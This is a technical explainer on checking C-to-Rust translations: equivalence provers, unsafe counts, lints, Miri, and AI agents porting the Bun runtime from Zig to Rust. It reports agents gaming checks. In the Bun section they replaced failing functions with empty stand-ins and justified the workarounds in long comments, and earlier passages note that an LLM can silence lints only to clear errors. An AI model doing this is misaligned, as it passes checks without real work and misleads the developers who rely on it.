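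In one of their examples, a function copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The check goes as follows:

1. The tool compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate language.
2. One agent matches the arguments. C passes a pointer and a length, Rust passes a slice, and the agent records that both represent one list.
3. The tool writes the theorem and fills in the parts of the proof that are the same for every program.
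4. A second agent proves the rest. For the loop, its invariant is that both programs hold the same sorted list and are about to compare the same two neighbours. It then shows that one round either ends both loops with the same answer or leaves the invariant true for the next round.
5. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, checks the proof. The second agent cannot weaken the theorem, so a mistake in its reasoning makes the check fail.

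Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate the 519 C programs in VERT's benchmark collection, then ran R2C2 and the two older tools on the translations.

| Tool | Found no difference | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 (proved, with no loop bound) | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 cases the harness supplied impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32, VERT required identical results even though the C program's behaviour was undefined.

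R2C2 also raises false alarms. Of its 26 counterexamples, 23 came from C code with undefined behaviour, usually integer overflow. The compiler had given that code a definite result, and R2C2 required the Rust program to match it, so someone has to check each counterexample against the C source.

The other three were real. In one, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. For a string of $2^{32} + 3$ characters, the stored length is 3, so the C program processes three characters, while the Rust version goes through the whole string and panics. A test suite would be unlikely to include a string of four billion characters.

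A check with GPT-6.1 Sol took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The most expensive check, for a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Stronger models were faster on the hardest programs but cost at least twice as much.

These programs average 13 lines. The largest program R2C2 has handled is the reference implementation of the QOI image format, with 312 lines of C. Proving equivalence took 12.6 hours for the function that reads an image file and 7 hours for the one that writes it. The smallest interpreter in the Reboot experiment has 6,000 lines. Kim and colleagues found that proof time rises with the length of the compiled code and with the number of loops and function calls, so whole-program proofs at that size are not yet practical. Proving each function separately would help, but each proof would then need assumptions about what the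 function's callers guarantee.

### Rules without a proof

A translator that has been proved correct, like Leroy's C compiler CompCert, does not need a new proof for each program it translates. According to Kim and colleagues, nobody has proved any C-to-Rust translator correct.

*Scylla* (Fromherz and Protzenko, 2024) translates C using formal rules, which makes its output predictable. The output is safe Rust, so the Rust compiler rules out memory errors. The formal rules alone don't prove that the translation preserves behaviour, and some of them can change it. Suppose a C program makes `y` point to an array `x` and writes 1 through `y`, which changes `x`. If the Rust version of `y` has to own its data, the translation copies the array, and the write leaves `x` unchanged. Scylla therefore rejects any program that uses `x` afterwards.

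Scylla also rejects C code that uses `goto`, converts integers to pointers, or stores different types in the same memory without a tag recording which type is there. The programmer rewrites such code in C, where the existing tests still work, and tries again. With small changes of this kind, Scylla translated parts of two cryptographic libraries and the core of the bzip2 compression program.

One remaining risk is pointer arithmetic. C programs often divide an array into chunks by adding offsets to a pointer, and Scylla assumes that the chunks do not overlap. If they do, and Scylla can't detect the overlap in advance, the Rust program panics where the C program would have continued. Fromherz and Protzenko did not encounter this in any of the code they translated.

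### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs that its theorem allows. In R2C2, a person sets limits for each argument, for example that a number must be positive. The tool also allocates memory for each argument separately, so two pointers never overlap. The version of `store_both` with mutable references would therefore pass as a correct translation, even though C callers may pass the same address twice. The theorem also includes an agent's choice of which arguments correspond. Rocq cannot detect a bad choice, so a reviewer should read the theorem even without reading the proof.

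When a program calls a library, or C code through the foreign function interface, the prover needs a description of what that code does. R2C2 has descriptions of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions, and assumes without proof that the Rust ones are correct. Heimdall models 56 kernel helpers. A translation that still calls a large C library would need many more descriptions, and a mistake in one could make a false theorem provable. For file operations, R2C2 requires both versions to make the same sequence of calls. A translation that reads a file in one call instead of several would fail this check, although its user would see no difference.

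Two of R2C2's three genuine errors occur when the computer runs out of memory. The C function receives a null pointer and can continue, whereas the Rust version panics. Kim and colleagues point out that both translations would count as correct if the model assumed that allocation always succeeds. The translations are wrong only if the program has to keep running when memory runs out.

Code that uses threads is another gap. Heimdall compares the number of atomic operations, which threads use to update shared data safely, in the two pieces of bytecode. Its developers call this a coarse heuristic, since equal totals do not show that the operations are in the right places.

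The refinement formula gives some protection against undefined behaviour in the Rust program. If the compiled Rust reads outside an array, it counts as having every possible behaviour, so the proof fails unless the C program is also undefined on that input. But R2C2 also replaces some undefined values in the compiled code with zeros, which Kim and colleagues justify by assuming that the translation is entirely safe Rust. Their guarantee therefore does not cover ports with unsafe blocks.

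Heimdall's translations contain 15.5 unsafe operations on average. A separate set of pattern rules rejects the riskier uses, but the equivalence proof covers the bytecode and does not show that the Rust source follows the aliasing rules. This matters little for the program that the kernel loads, because the proof covers that same bytecode. A newer Rust compiler could turn the same source into different bytecode, so the developers would have to repeat the proof after each compiler upgrade.

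## Static and run-time checks on Rust code: unsafe counts, lints and Miri

Neither R2C2 nor Heimdall proves that unsafe Rust source follows the language's rules, so someone still has to check a port's unsafe blocks for undefined behaviour. Developers usually count the unsafe code, turn on lints, and run the tests in Miri. These checks examine only the Rust code, so they can't detect a port that follows Rust's rules but returns the wrong answer.

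### What C2Rust's output looks like

Studies of unsafe code often start from C2Rust's output, because nearly all of it is unsafe. C2Rust's version of `to_int` would look roughly like this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn to_int(
    f: *const frac,
    out: *mut libc::c_int,
) -> libc::c_int {
    if (*f).den == 0 as libc::c_int {
        return -(1 as libc::c_int);
    }
    *out = (*f).num / (*f).den;
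    return 0 as libc::c_int;
}
```

The whole function is unsafe, its pointers are raw, and `extern "C"` lets C code call it. Global variables become `static mut`. The C expression `p[n]` becomes `*p.offset(n as isize)`, with no bounds check, because a C pointer carries no length. The program still allocates memory with C's `malloc` and releases it with `free`.

C2Rust translates each C file separately, so a structure that several files share becomes several distinct Rust types. It also expands C macros. In the `cat` command, one line of C that reports a read error became about 40 lines of Rust, including an `if 0 != 0` branch that can never run.

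Hong and Ryu list the unsafe features in this output and describe the progress on replacing them automatically. By November 2025, researchers had written analyses for pointers to single objects, locks and tagged unions. Pointers into arrays, file operations, subprocesses and untyped `void *` arguments were still open problems.

### Using an LLM to remove unsafe code

*C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to rewrite C2Rust's output in pieces of at most 150 lines. It handles each function before the functions that call it, because calling an unsafe function requires an unsafe block. After each rewrite, it compiles the whole program and runs the end-to-end tests. If five attempts fail, it keeps the unsafe version of that piece.

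The team used GPT-4o mini on seven GNU command-line tools, all of which still passed their tests afterwards. The table gives the counts before and after.

| Program | Raw pointer declarations | Raw pointer dereferences | Lines of unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 192 → 120 | 317 → 240 | 5,625 → 4,189 |
| head | 192 → 141 | 442 → 351 | 6,245 → 4,699 |
| pwd | 164 → 129 | 295 → 225 | 4,201 → 3,151 |
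| split | 252 → 214 | 656 → 540 | 11,324 → 9,250 |
| tail | 389 → 297 | 1,092 → 847 | 11,663 → 8,818 |
| truncate | 156 → 124 | 326 → 263 | 5,544 → 4,443 |
| uniq | 227 → 166 | 343 → 250 | 6,066 → 4,397 |

On average, the unsafe lines fell by 24%. Most remained, partly because the tool rewrites functions but not structure definitions, and any code that uses a structure full of raw pointers has to stay unsafe. The LLM also usually wrapped calls to C functions in unsafe blocks instead of replacing them with Rust equivalents. A stronger model might remove more.

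Some of the fall in unsafe lines has nothing to do with safety. Deleting the `if 0 != 0` branch in `cat` removes unsafe lines that could never run. Nitin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool could also lower the count by joining lines.

Different counts of unsafe code can move in opposite directions. CROWN, a rule-based tool that works out which pointers own their data, cut the raw pointer dereferences in a program called lil from 1,668 to 756 but raised the number of unsafe type casts from 1,809 to 3,383. Laertes, the pointer-converting tool described earlier, left every raw pointer in a library of financial indicators unchanged but increased the unsafe lines from 17,671 to 25,594. Nitin and colleagues' own tool cut the unsafe lines in one of these programs by 61%, but the programs had no end-to-end tests, so this reduction is not evidence that the program still works.

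Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, took the process further on one program, iodine, which is about 12,500 lines of C and carries internet traffic inside domain name lookups on networks that allow nothing else. In his "Ship of Theseus" method, named after the ship whose planks were replaced one by one, an agent rewrote C2Rust's output one function at a time, while a person chose the order and handled the exceptions.

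| Item in the Rust code | C2Rust's output | Final port |
|---|---|---|
| `unsafe extern "C"` declarations | 178 | 5 |
| `no_mangle` marks, which keep a function's name visible to C | 73 | 6 |
| Uses of pointer arithmetic | 319 | 99 |
| Raw copies and writes of memory | 144 | 99 |
| `static mut` globals | 37 | 0 |

The work took a developer 37 hours. Sartakov deliberately leaves out the total number of unsafe blocks. A good rewrite can raise that number, because it removes `unsafe` from a function's signature and puts small blocks around the few lines that need it.

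After each of the 168 function rewrites and each change to a global, the system sent real traffic through the tunnel for at least 30 seconds, downloaded a file and checked the message format. These tests caught errors in code that had compiled, including a missing zero byte at the end of a string. They also caught a fault introduced by removing unsafe code. When Sartakov put three globals behind locks at once, the tunnel connected but transferred nothing, because parts of the program were waiting for each other's locks. The original C program could not fail in this way because its globals had no locks. Wrapping one global at a time and testing after each change exposed the two faulty patterns. Sartakov reports no Miri run.

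### An unsound function with a safe signature

An unsafe count can fall while the program gets worse. Suppose a C program has a global counter called `hits`, and 40 functions use it. In C2Rust's output, all 40 are unsafe. An LLM that has to reduce the unsafe code could write this:

```rust
static mut HITS: i32 = 0;

fn hits() -> &'static mut i32 {
    unsafe { &mut *&raw mut HITS }
}
```

The 40 functions can now call `hits()` without unsafe code of their own, so one unsafe block replaces all of theirs. But safe code can also call `store_both(hits(), hits())`, which passes two mutable references to the same integer. As the section on theory explained, an optimised build may then return 10 where the C program returns 20. C2Rust's version, which uses raw pointers, would return 20.

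`hits` is unsound because its signature allows calls that its body can't handle. The function it replaced was at least marked `unsafe`, a warning that callers had to check something. A reviewer who searches the port for `unsafe` will find `hits` but not the faulty call, which is in safe code and may be in another file.

The same question arises in iodine. The first of Sartakov's five criteria for good Rust is that no function signature exposes `unsafe` to its callers. Some of the remaining pointer arithmetic finds a user by moving a pointer forward `i` places in an array that C code allocated. A function with a safe signature that does this is sound only if something guarantees that `i` is within the array, and no count measures whether that guarantee exists. Replacing a global with an atomic integer or a lock, as Sartakov did, avoids the problem with `hits` because the program never hands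 out an unrestricted mutable reference.

A count of zero is much more useful than a small one. If a crate (a library or program that the Rust compiler compiles as one unit) contains no unsafe code, its own source can't cause undefined behaviour, though a library it uses could. The crate can still give wrong answers, as Reboot's six interpreters did.

### Flaws that come over from C

People port C to Rust largely to get rid of security flaws. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) ran a bounded model checker on 2,653 C programs from the CodeNet collection before six LLMs translated them into Rust. The checker found 10,375 flaws that could be security risks in production code. The most common were buffer overflows (3,258), accesses outside an array (2,951), arithmetic overflows (2,859) and uses of a null pointer (753).

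In safe Rust, an access outside an array makes the program panic instead of corrupting memory. By default, a release build does not panic on arithmetic overflow. Rust has functions such as `checked_add` that report an overflow, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used them. The team also read translations of C programs with overflow flaws and found that the flaw was often still there.

Such a translation is still semantically equivalent, because signed overflow is undefined in C, but the flaw can cause harm. If a program multiplies two numbers to get a buffer's size and the result wraps around to a small number, the buffer will be too short. Safe Rust code panics when it writes past the end, while code that writes through a raw pointer overruns the buffer, as the C program did. An unsafe count would not show which of these a port does.

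### Lint levels

A lint can catch some of these mistakes when the program is compiled. Rust's *Lint Levels* describes six settings for each lint:

- `allow` switches it off.
- `expect` also hides its reports, but gives a warning if there was nothing to hide, so that outdated exceptions come to light.
- `warn` prints a warning and lets the build continue.
- `force-warn` prints a warning that nothing in the source code can switch off.
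- `deny` stops the build with an error.
- `forbid` does the same, and the source code cannot lower it.

Every lint has a default level, which a project can change with one line at the top of a crate's main file:

```rust
#![allow(static_mut_refs, mutable_transmutes)]
```

This line switches off two lints in every file of the crate. C2Rust has put a similar line in the code it generates. Most of the lints it switches off concern naming and unused code, but it has also switched off `mutable_transmutes`, which reports a form of undefined behaviour.

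A crate can also keep a lint at `deny` while a single function switches it off, because the setting closest to the code takes precedence. Cargo, Rust's build tool, silences ordinary lints in a project's dependencies, so someone who uses a translated library will not see lint warnings about its code.

A build without warnings means little unless the reviewer knows the lint levels. The compiler option `--force-warn`, followed by a lint's name, restores all of that lint's reports, even where the source files allow it. For a new port, `forbid` is safer than `deny` because an agent trying to get a clean build can't simply add an exception.

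### Four lints about aliasing

Four lints look for ways of creating mutable references that break the aliasing rules. Here is a short example that triggers each of them:

```rust
// static_mut_refs
static mut COUNT: i32 = 0;
fn add() { unsafe { let c = &mut COUNT; *c += 1; } }

// invalid_reference_casting
fn add_one(n: &i32) {
    unsafe { *(n as *const i32 as *mut i32) += 1; } }

// mutable_transmutes
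let n = 5;
let m = unsafe { std::mem::transmute::<&i32, &mut i32>(&n) };

// mut_from_ref
struct Slot { ptr: *mut i32 }
fn get(s: &Slot) -> &mut i32 { unsafe { &mut *s.ptr } }
```

The **`static_mut_refs`** lint reports references to mutable globals. It is an error in the 2024 edition and, according to Rust's *Warn-by-default Lints*, `warn` by default in older editions. A project chooses its edition, so the same code can give a warning in one port and an error in another. If `NUMS` is a mutable global that holds a list, calling `NUMS.len()` creates a reference even though the source has no `&`. The lint may report harmless code, such as `add`, which is fine as long as nothing else uses `COUNT` at the same time.

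**`invalid_reference_casting`** reports code that turns a shared reference into a mutable pointer and writes through it. Rust's *Deny-by-default Lints* includes it. The pattern is natural in code translated from C, where a programmer can cast away `const`. This lint's reports are much stronger evidence of an error, because writing to an ordinary integer behind a shared reference is always undefined behaviour.

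The **`mutable_transmutes`** lint is also `deny` by default. A transmute reinterprets a value's bits as another type, and this lint flags transmutes that turn a shared reference into a mutable one. That conversion is undefined behaviour even if the program never uses the result.

**`mut_from_ref`** is a lint in Clippy, a separate tool that ordinary builds do not run, and is `deny` by default. It reports functions that take a shared reference and use unsafe code to return a mutable one. Shared references can be copied freely, so safe code could call `get` twice on the same `Slot` and hold two mutable references to one integer.

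None of the four checks flags `hits`. It creates its reference from a raw pointer, which `static_mut_refs` accepts, and `mut_from_ref` doesn't apply because `hits` takes no shared reference. The Rust Project mentions this use of a raw pointer as an option for programmers who have made sure that no two references conflict. An LLM can use the same form just to remove the error, and `static_mut_refs` accepts it in both cases.

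Splitting a mistake between two functions also hides it:

```rust
unsafe fn bump(p: *mut i32) { unsafe { *p += 1; } }
fn add_one(n: &i32) { unsafe { bump(n as *const i32 as *mut i32) } }
```

This version of `add_one` has the same undefined behaviour as the one above, but `invalid_reference_casting` does not report it. `bump` receives a raw pointer, and writing through a raw pointer is often legal. The new `add_one` only makes a cast, which is harmless if `bump` never writes. Many C functions take a pointer without `const` and only read from it, so a lint that reported every such cast would give many false alarms.

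### Why lints miss aliasing through a callback

The function `update` from the section on theory calls a callback between two writes through a mutable reference. A port could call it like this:

```rust
update(hits(), || println!("{}", hits()));
```

As explained there, this is undefined behaviour if the callback reads the same integer, and here it does. The error involves three pieces of code, and each looks fine by itself:

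1. `update` takes a mutable reference and calls a function. Nothing in it shows what the callback will do.
2. The callback prints a number that it gets from a safe function.
3. `hits` returns a reference to a global, which is legal if no other reference is in use.

A lint that examines one function at a time covers only one of these pieces. To find the error, a tool would have to determine which callbacks can reach each call of `update`, and which memory each callback can touch. Event-driven programs often keep their callbacks in a table that they fill at run time. A lint could instead report every function that holds a mutable reference while it calls a callback, but it would then flag a large part of a correct program. The Rust Project discourages references to mutable globals for the same reason. Using them correctly requires reasoning about the whole program, which is especially hard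 if a function can be entered again before it has finished.

Some lints compare distant parts of a crate when the comparison is simple. For example, `clashing_extern_declarations` warns if two places declare the same C function with different types. Such mismatched declarations broke C2Rust's translation of SPHINCS+.

### How Miri finds what the lints miss

Miri runs a program by interpreting the compiler's intermediate form of it, rather than executing machine code, and checks each step. It records whether the program has allocated and initialised each byte of memory, and which references may currently use that byte. The command `cargo miri test` runs a project's tests this way. Miri reports aliasing errors, reads outside an allocation, uses of freed memory, misaligned pointers, values that are invalid for their type, data races, and memory that the program never frees.

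A test that calls `store_both(hits(), hits())` passes in a debug build but fails in Miri. The second call to `hits` removes the first reference's tag from the stack, as in the earlier Stacked Borrows example, and Miri reports undefined behaviour when `store_both` receives that reference.

With an extra setting, Miri also prints where the program created a tag and where the tag became invalid. In a large port, the two places may be thousands of lines apart. Miri catches the callback in the same way, because its check doesn't depend on how the program reached the second reference. It has found overlapping mutable references in the standard library's linked list, double-ended queue and B-tree map, all written by Rust experts.

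Miri applies Stacked Borrows by default, and a setting switches it to Tree Borrows. According to its documentation, the Rust Project expects Rust's final aliasing rules to be stricter than Tree Borrows, so a careful team would run its tests under both models.

### What a clean Miri run is worth

Miri checks only the code that the tests run, with the data that they use. Farrukh and colleagues ran Miri and two static analysers, Rudra and RAPx, on their translations, and none of the three tools reported a problem. Reading the code by hand, the team then found a memory error in a translation by GPT-4o. The program keeps sorted data in a tree, and to insert an item it has to move later items one place to the right. The C loop counts down:

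```c
for (i = leaf->num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--)
```

GPT-4o wrote this:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys .. insertion_point).rev()
```

A Rust range has to start at its lower end, even if `rev()` runs it backwards. When the leaf holds one item and a new one is inserted at position 0, the range is `1..0`, which is empty, so the loop moves nothing. One pointer in the leaf stays null, and a later search that follows it crashes. The mistake is an ordinary loop error that became a memory error because the code is unsafe. Miri would stop at the null pointer if a test inserted items in that order and then searched, so the tests run under Miri probably never did both.

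Miri found no undefined behaviour in the team's tests, but there was little to find. The programs were short solutions to programming exercises, and between 0.9% and 4.4% of the translations, depending on the model, contained any unsafe code. The published Rust libraries that Villani and colleagues tested are probably a better guide to a port with many unsafe blocks, such as Bun's.

Miri may be unable to check much of a real port. It can't run most code in other languages or most operating system functions, and it does not support networking. It could not run the traffic tests that Sartakov relied on, though it could run tests of iodine's text encoders. The seven command-line tools that Nitin and colleagues translated still call C functions. Systems such as SACTOR and IDEAS, which test mixtures of C and Rust, have the same problem until no C code remains. An experimental setting lets Miri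 call compiled C libraries, but Miri then stops tracking some details of the memory the two languages share and can miss errors there.

If a program has threads, each Miri run follows only one possible order of events. One Miri setting repeats the tests with 64 different random seeds, but this is slow and still covers only a small part of the possible executions.

The meaning of "passes Miri" also depends on how the team ran Miri. Developers can mark tests for Miri to skip, and one setting turns off the aliasing checks. Miri also stops at the first undefined behaviour it finds, so a large test suite with one reported error may contain many more. The test runner cargo-nextest starts Miri separately for each test, so it lists every test that fails.

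The Rust Project states that a clean Miri run, like a passing test suite, cannot show that code is sound. If no test of `hits` holds two of its results at the same time, Miri reports no error in it. Safe code that does hold two results will still compile and trigger the error.

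## A deployed port: Bun's move from Zig to Rust and the errors found after its tests passed

Most of the translated programs described so far have no more than a few thousand lines, and few people depend on the translations. Bun, a JavaScript runtime, had 535,496 lines of Zig, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager, a test runner, a web server and a bundler, which combines many source files into a few. In May 2026, AI agents ported it to Rust in 11 days.

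Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the port, describes how he did it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the agents used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic benefits if the port looks like a success. The code is public, however, and outsiders have examined it. For *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (2026), the GitHub user michaellady used research agents to go through the port's history, including documents that Bun's team deleted just before adding the port to the main version of the code (the merge).

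### How the agents worked

Zig requires programmers to free memory by hand, which is harder than usual in Bun because the JavaScript engine frees JavaScript objects automatically while Bun's own code has to free everything else. Bun's last Zig release fixed several crashes in which a JavaScript callback closed or resized something that Bun's native code was still using. Sumner chose Rust because many of these mistakes are compiler errors in safe Rust.

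He decided to port everything at once and keep the structure of the Zig program, so the team could compare the two versions side by side and move to more natural Rust later. Keeping the structure also carried over Zig's pointers. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks.

The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results down as a porting guide.
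2. Agents read every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and recorded its lifetime in a table. According to michaellady, the table had 2,253 rows, one for each pointer field.
3. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 Zig files. The result did not have to compile yet.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents got Bun's commands to run, and then repaired the code behind each failing test.

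The table listed Rust types for pointers, which an agent working on one file could not determine. Chen and colleagues' linked-list example showed that the right type can depend on code elsewhere in the program. In Bun's table, a pointer that owned its memory became a `Box`, one with several owners became a type that counts them, and one that pointed back to a parent object stayed raw. Under the guide, agents had to use the table's type instead of guessing from the file, and leave a to-do comment where they could not translate something confidently.

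At the busiest times, 64 agents worked at once, in four groups that each had their own copy of the code. One agent made each change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate conversations, with instructions to look for reasons why the code was wrong. One of them caught this error, shown here in shortened form:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
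    pipe.close(on_pipe_close)
}
```

Here `pipe` is a `Box`. The call to `close` starts closing the pipe through libuv, a C library for input and output. libuv finishes later and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the memory. But Rust frees the box as soon as this branch ends, so libuv is left with a pointer to freed memory, and the callback frees it a second time. This is the error with two owners described in the section on theory, and the code still compiled. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe)`, which stops Rust from freeing the box automatically.

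Some of the problems came from Sumner's instructions to the agents. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents were undoing each other's work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. When he asked for all the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify their workarounds. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He generally changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work instead of correcting the code by hand.

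Up to the merge, the port used 5.9 billion input tokens at full price, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices, these cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and that Bun would never have spent that time. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the price "an incredible deal".

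Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects that this figure leaves out the servers that run the tests and all the work after the merge. He estimates a total of nearly $800,000 by late July, assuming a cost of $10,000 a day. Sumner's figure of $165,000 stops at the merge, so the true total must be higher.

### The test suite that decided when the port was done

Bun's team had written its tests in TypeScript. The tests run JavaScript code in Bun and check what it does, so they work the same way whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Willison calls this a crucial factor because the old tests could serve as a conformance suite for the new program. Gergely says a similar port would require an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens.

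Sumner gives these counts for three of the platforms:

| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13, x64 | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14, ARM | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019, x64 | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

The last column counts how many times the tests ran a check, so a loop that checks a thousand values adds a thousand. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May one build passed every test on Linux, macOS and Windows, on both x64 and ARM processors. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, tried some commands, and merged the port.

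This is far more testing than any benchmark in the earlier sections provides. But Bun's developers wrote the expected results. michaellady points out that the agents' test loop never ran the Zig and Rust builds on the same inputs and compared them, so it could not detect a difference in behaviour that no test covers. The agents also repaired the code against these same tests until all passed, so the perfect score is weak evidence about inputs outside the suite.

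Sumner reports "0 tests skipped or deleted". The branch's history is consistent with that, but shows that some tests changed along the way. michaellady found three such changes in the 48 hours before the merge. One reversed earlier edits to existing tests, another re-enabled a source-map test and a group of WebAssembly tests, and the third adjusted the nesting depth in tests of the parsers for TOML and JSONC, two configuration file formats.

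Sumner explains the third. One test gives the TOML parser tables nested 25,000 levels deep. The parser calls itself once for each level, and the test passes only if the parser runs out of stack space and throws a `RangeError`. The Rust version parsed the whole input without an error. Rust's compiler marks where each local variable starts and stops being in use, which lets LLVM reuse the space, so each level of nesting takes up less of the stack. An input has to be nested more deeply to cause the same error.

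This edit was reasonable because the test checks that the parser throws an error instead of crashing, and no user should rely on the exact depth at which that happens. michaellady sees the three changes as a sign that the team was fitting the tests to the new program. That description suits the third change, but the other two brought the suite closer to its original form.

### Regressions in code that looks the same in both languages

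By 8 July, Bun's team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the port, and had fixed them all. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. He explains four ways this happened.

The first concerns assertions, which check that something the programmer believes is true. Simplified, the Zig line and its translation were:

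```rust
// Zig:  assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == index);
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == index);
```

The call adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a running web page when a programmer edits its code. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument and adds the file. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro that disappears from release builds, along with everything inside its brackets. The port therefore added the file only in debug builds, and hot reloading failed for some React projects in the release builds that users run. A correct translation makes the call on a separate line and puts only the comparison in the assertion.

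The second error concerns text in UTF-16, an encoding that uses two bytes for each unit of text. Bun's Zig helper for reading bytes as UTF-16 divided the length by two and ignored any odd byte at the end. The Rust library function that replaced it panics if the length is odd. When a program called `Blob.text()` on data that began with a UTF-16 marker followed by an odd number of bytes, the old Bun returned a string and the new one crashed. The team restored the old behaviour by rounding the length down to an even number.

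Differential testing with plain random bytes would not have found this crash quickly, because only about one input in 65,536 starts with the two-byte marker, and half of those have an even length and don't trigger it.

The third regression combined a porting error with an old bug. Bun keeps one copy of every long file name it encounters, first in a main list and then in overflow blocks. In Zig, each block held 2,048 names. The agent that ported the code did not have this number to hand and wrote 64, with a comment that a later phase would fill in the right value. Nobody did. The limits that Sumner gives fit a main list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 blocks:

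$$8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 2{,}048 \approx 8.4 \text{ million}, \qquad 8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 64 = 270{,}272$$

No real project had come near the first limit, but some reached the second. There they hit a bug that the agents had faithfully copied from the Zig code, an access one position past the end of an array. On Linux and macOS, Bun's team had built the Zig version without bounds checks, so it would have written outside the array. Rust checks bounds in release builds too, so the port panicked. The wrong block size is a mistranslation, because it brought ordinary projects to a point that the Zig version never reached in practice. The panic itself is not a mistranslation under the definition of semantic equivalence, because the Zig program's behaviour was undefined at that point.

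The fourth error affected coloured text in the terminal. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which a function called `pretty` turns into colour codes. In Zig, this happens at compile time, before the program inserts any values into the message. The Rust function received the finished message, so it also processed the inserted values. `bun update -i` prints package names as links, and the code that closes a link ends with a backslash. The function treated this backslash and the marker after it as one unit, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. The team replaced the function with a macro, which processes the message template before the values go in.

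The Rust compiler could not have caught any of these four mistakes, because all of them can occur in safe Rust. Finding them takes either a reader who knows both languages well or a run on the right input. For the first mistake, that run must also use a release build.

### An audit of 26 differences between Zig and Rust

Before the merge, Bun's team also had a list, in one of the deleted documents, of 26 differences between Zig and Rust that make a literal translation change what the program does. Of these, 4 are high risk, 11 medium and 11 low. They follow three patterns.

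| Pattern | Cases | In Zig | In a literal Rust port | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to JavaScript | 7 | Passes on the reference the caller already holds | Adds another reference | One leaked reference for every call |
| Reusing a slot in a memory pool | 10 | Overwrites the old value without any clean-up | Runs the value's `Drop` code, if it has any | A leak, or a second free of the same memory |
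| Functions that cannot fail | 9 | The signature allows an error that never happens | The body can return a real error | A panic at a point marked "unreachable" |

In the first pattern, the port counts one owner too many, so the object stays in memory until the program ends.

Three of the four high-risk cases are leaks. One occurred each time a program read the `stdin` property of a process it had started with a pipe. A long-running program would eventually have been unable to open any more files. A related leak affected processes that took their input from a stream. The third occurred in every HTTP request and response, so a busy server's memory would have grown steadily. Tests that compare results would have missed these leaks because the results were correct. In the fourth case, a text conversion that could not fail in Zig could fail in the port, and about ten places that handle Windows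 file paths would then have panicked or silently ignored the error.

michaellady checked the merged code and found that the team had fixed the first and third leaks, but did not check the other two cases in detail. The code also contained 672 calls that panic with the message "unreachable". Most are probably harmless, but nobody knows how many the program can actually reach.

An audit of this kind is better at finding a pattern of mistakes than at finding every instance. The team made 22 changes to the code in the two days after the merge, and michaellady, going by their titles, counts five as fixes for faults in the port. One fixed a crash that occurred when a worker thread shut down, because the port had failed to count a reference. This is the same kind of mistake as the leaks above, in a place the audit had not listed. Other fixes corrected package names in which the port had changed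 the slashes, and let Bun once again load shared libraries that were part of a compiled program.

### Security fixes after the merge

One of the 22 changes was much larger than the rest. *Changelog* (2026), a log of changes to Bun's code, records on 16 May that the team had fixed 36 security problems that an attacker could reach, in the runtime, the package manager, the parsers, the HTTP code and the database drivers. michaellady gives the breakdown:

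- 13 were panics that untrusted input could cause.
- 10 concerned authentication or injection, in which an attacker's data ends up being treated as a command.
- 8 were memory errors.
- 3 could let an attacker overload the program.
- 2 concerned file permissions.

It is unclear how many of these errors the port introduced. Some of the panics may occur where the Zig version would have read outside an array without detecting the error, which is worse. The agents probably copied weak authentication checks unchanged from the Zig version, because they were told to copy its logic.

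The team also dropped three automatically generated fixes because they were faulty. One was meant to stop a leak in the encryption code and instead caused a use of freed memory. Another, in the YAML parser, stored temporary data in a field meant for data that lasts as long as the program. The third was supposed to stop an archive from writing files outside its folder, but the check it added had no effect. So at least some of the agents' repairs needed as much checking as the port did.

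By 8 July the team had completed 11 further rounds of security review with Anthropic's Claude Code Security and had started fuzzing every parser in Bun around the clock, including those for JavaScript, CSS, version numbers and patch files. The fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times. Claude wrote about 15 fixes as a result, and people reviewed them. This is good evidence that the parsers rarely crash, but it doesn't show that they return the same results as before.

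### Andrew Kelley's objection

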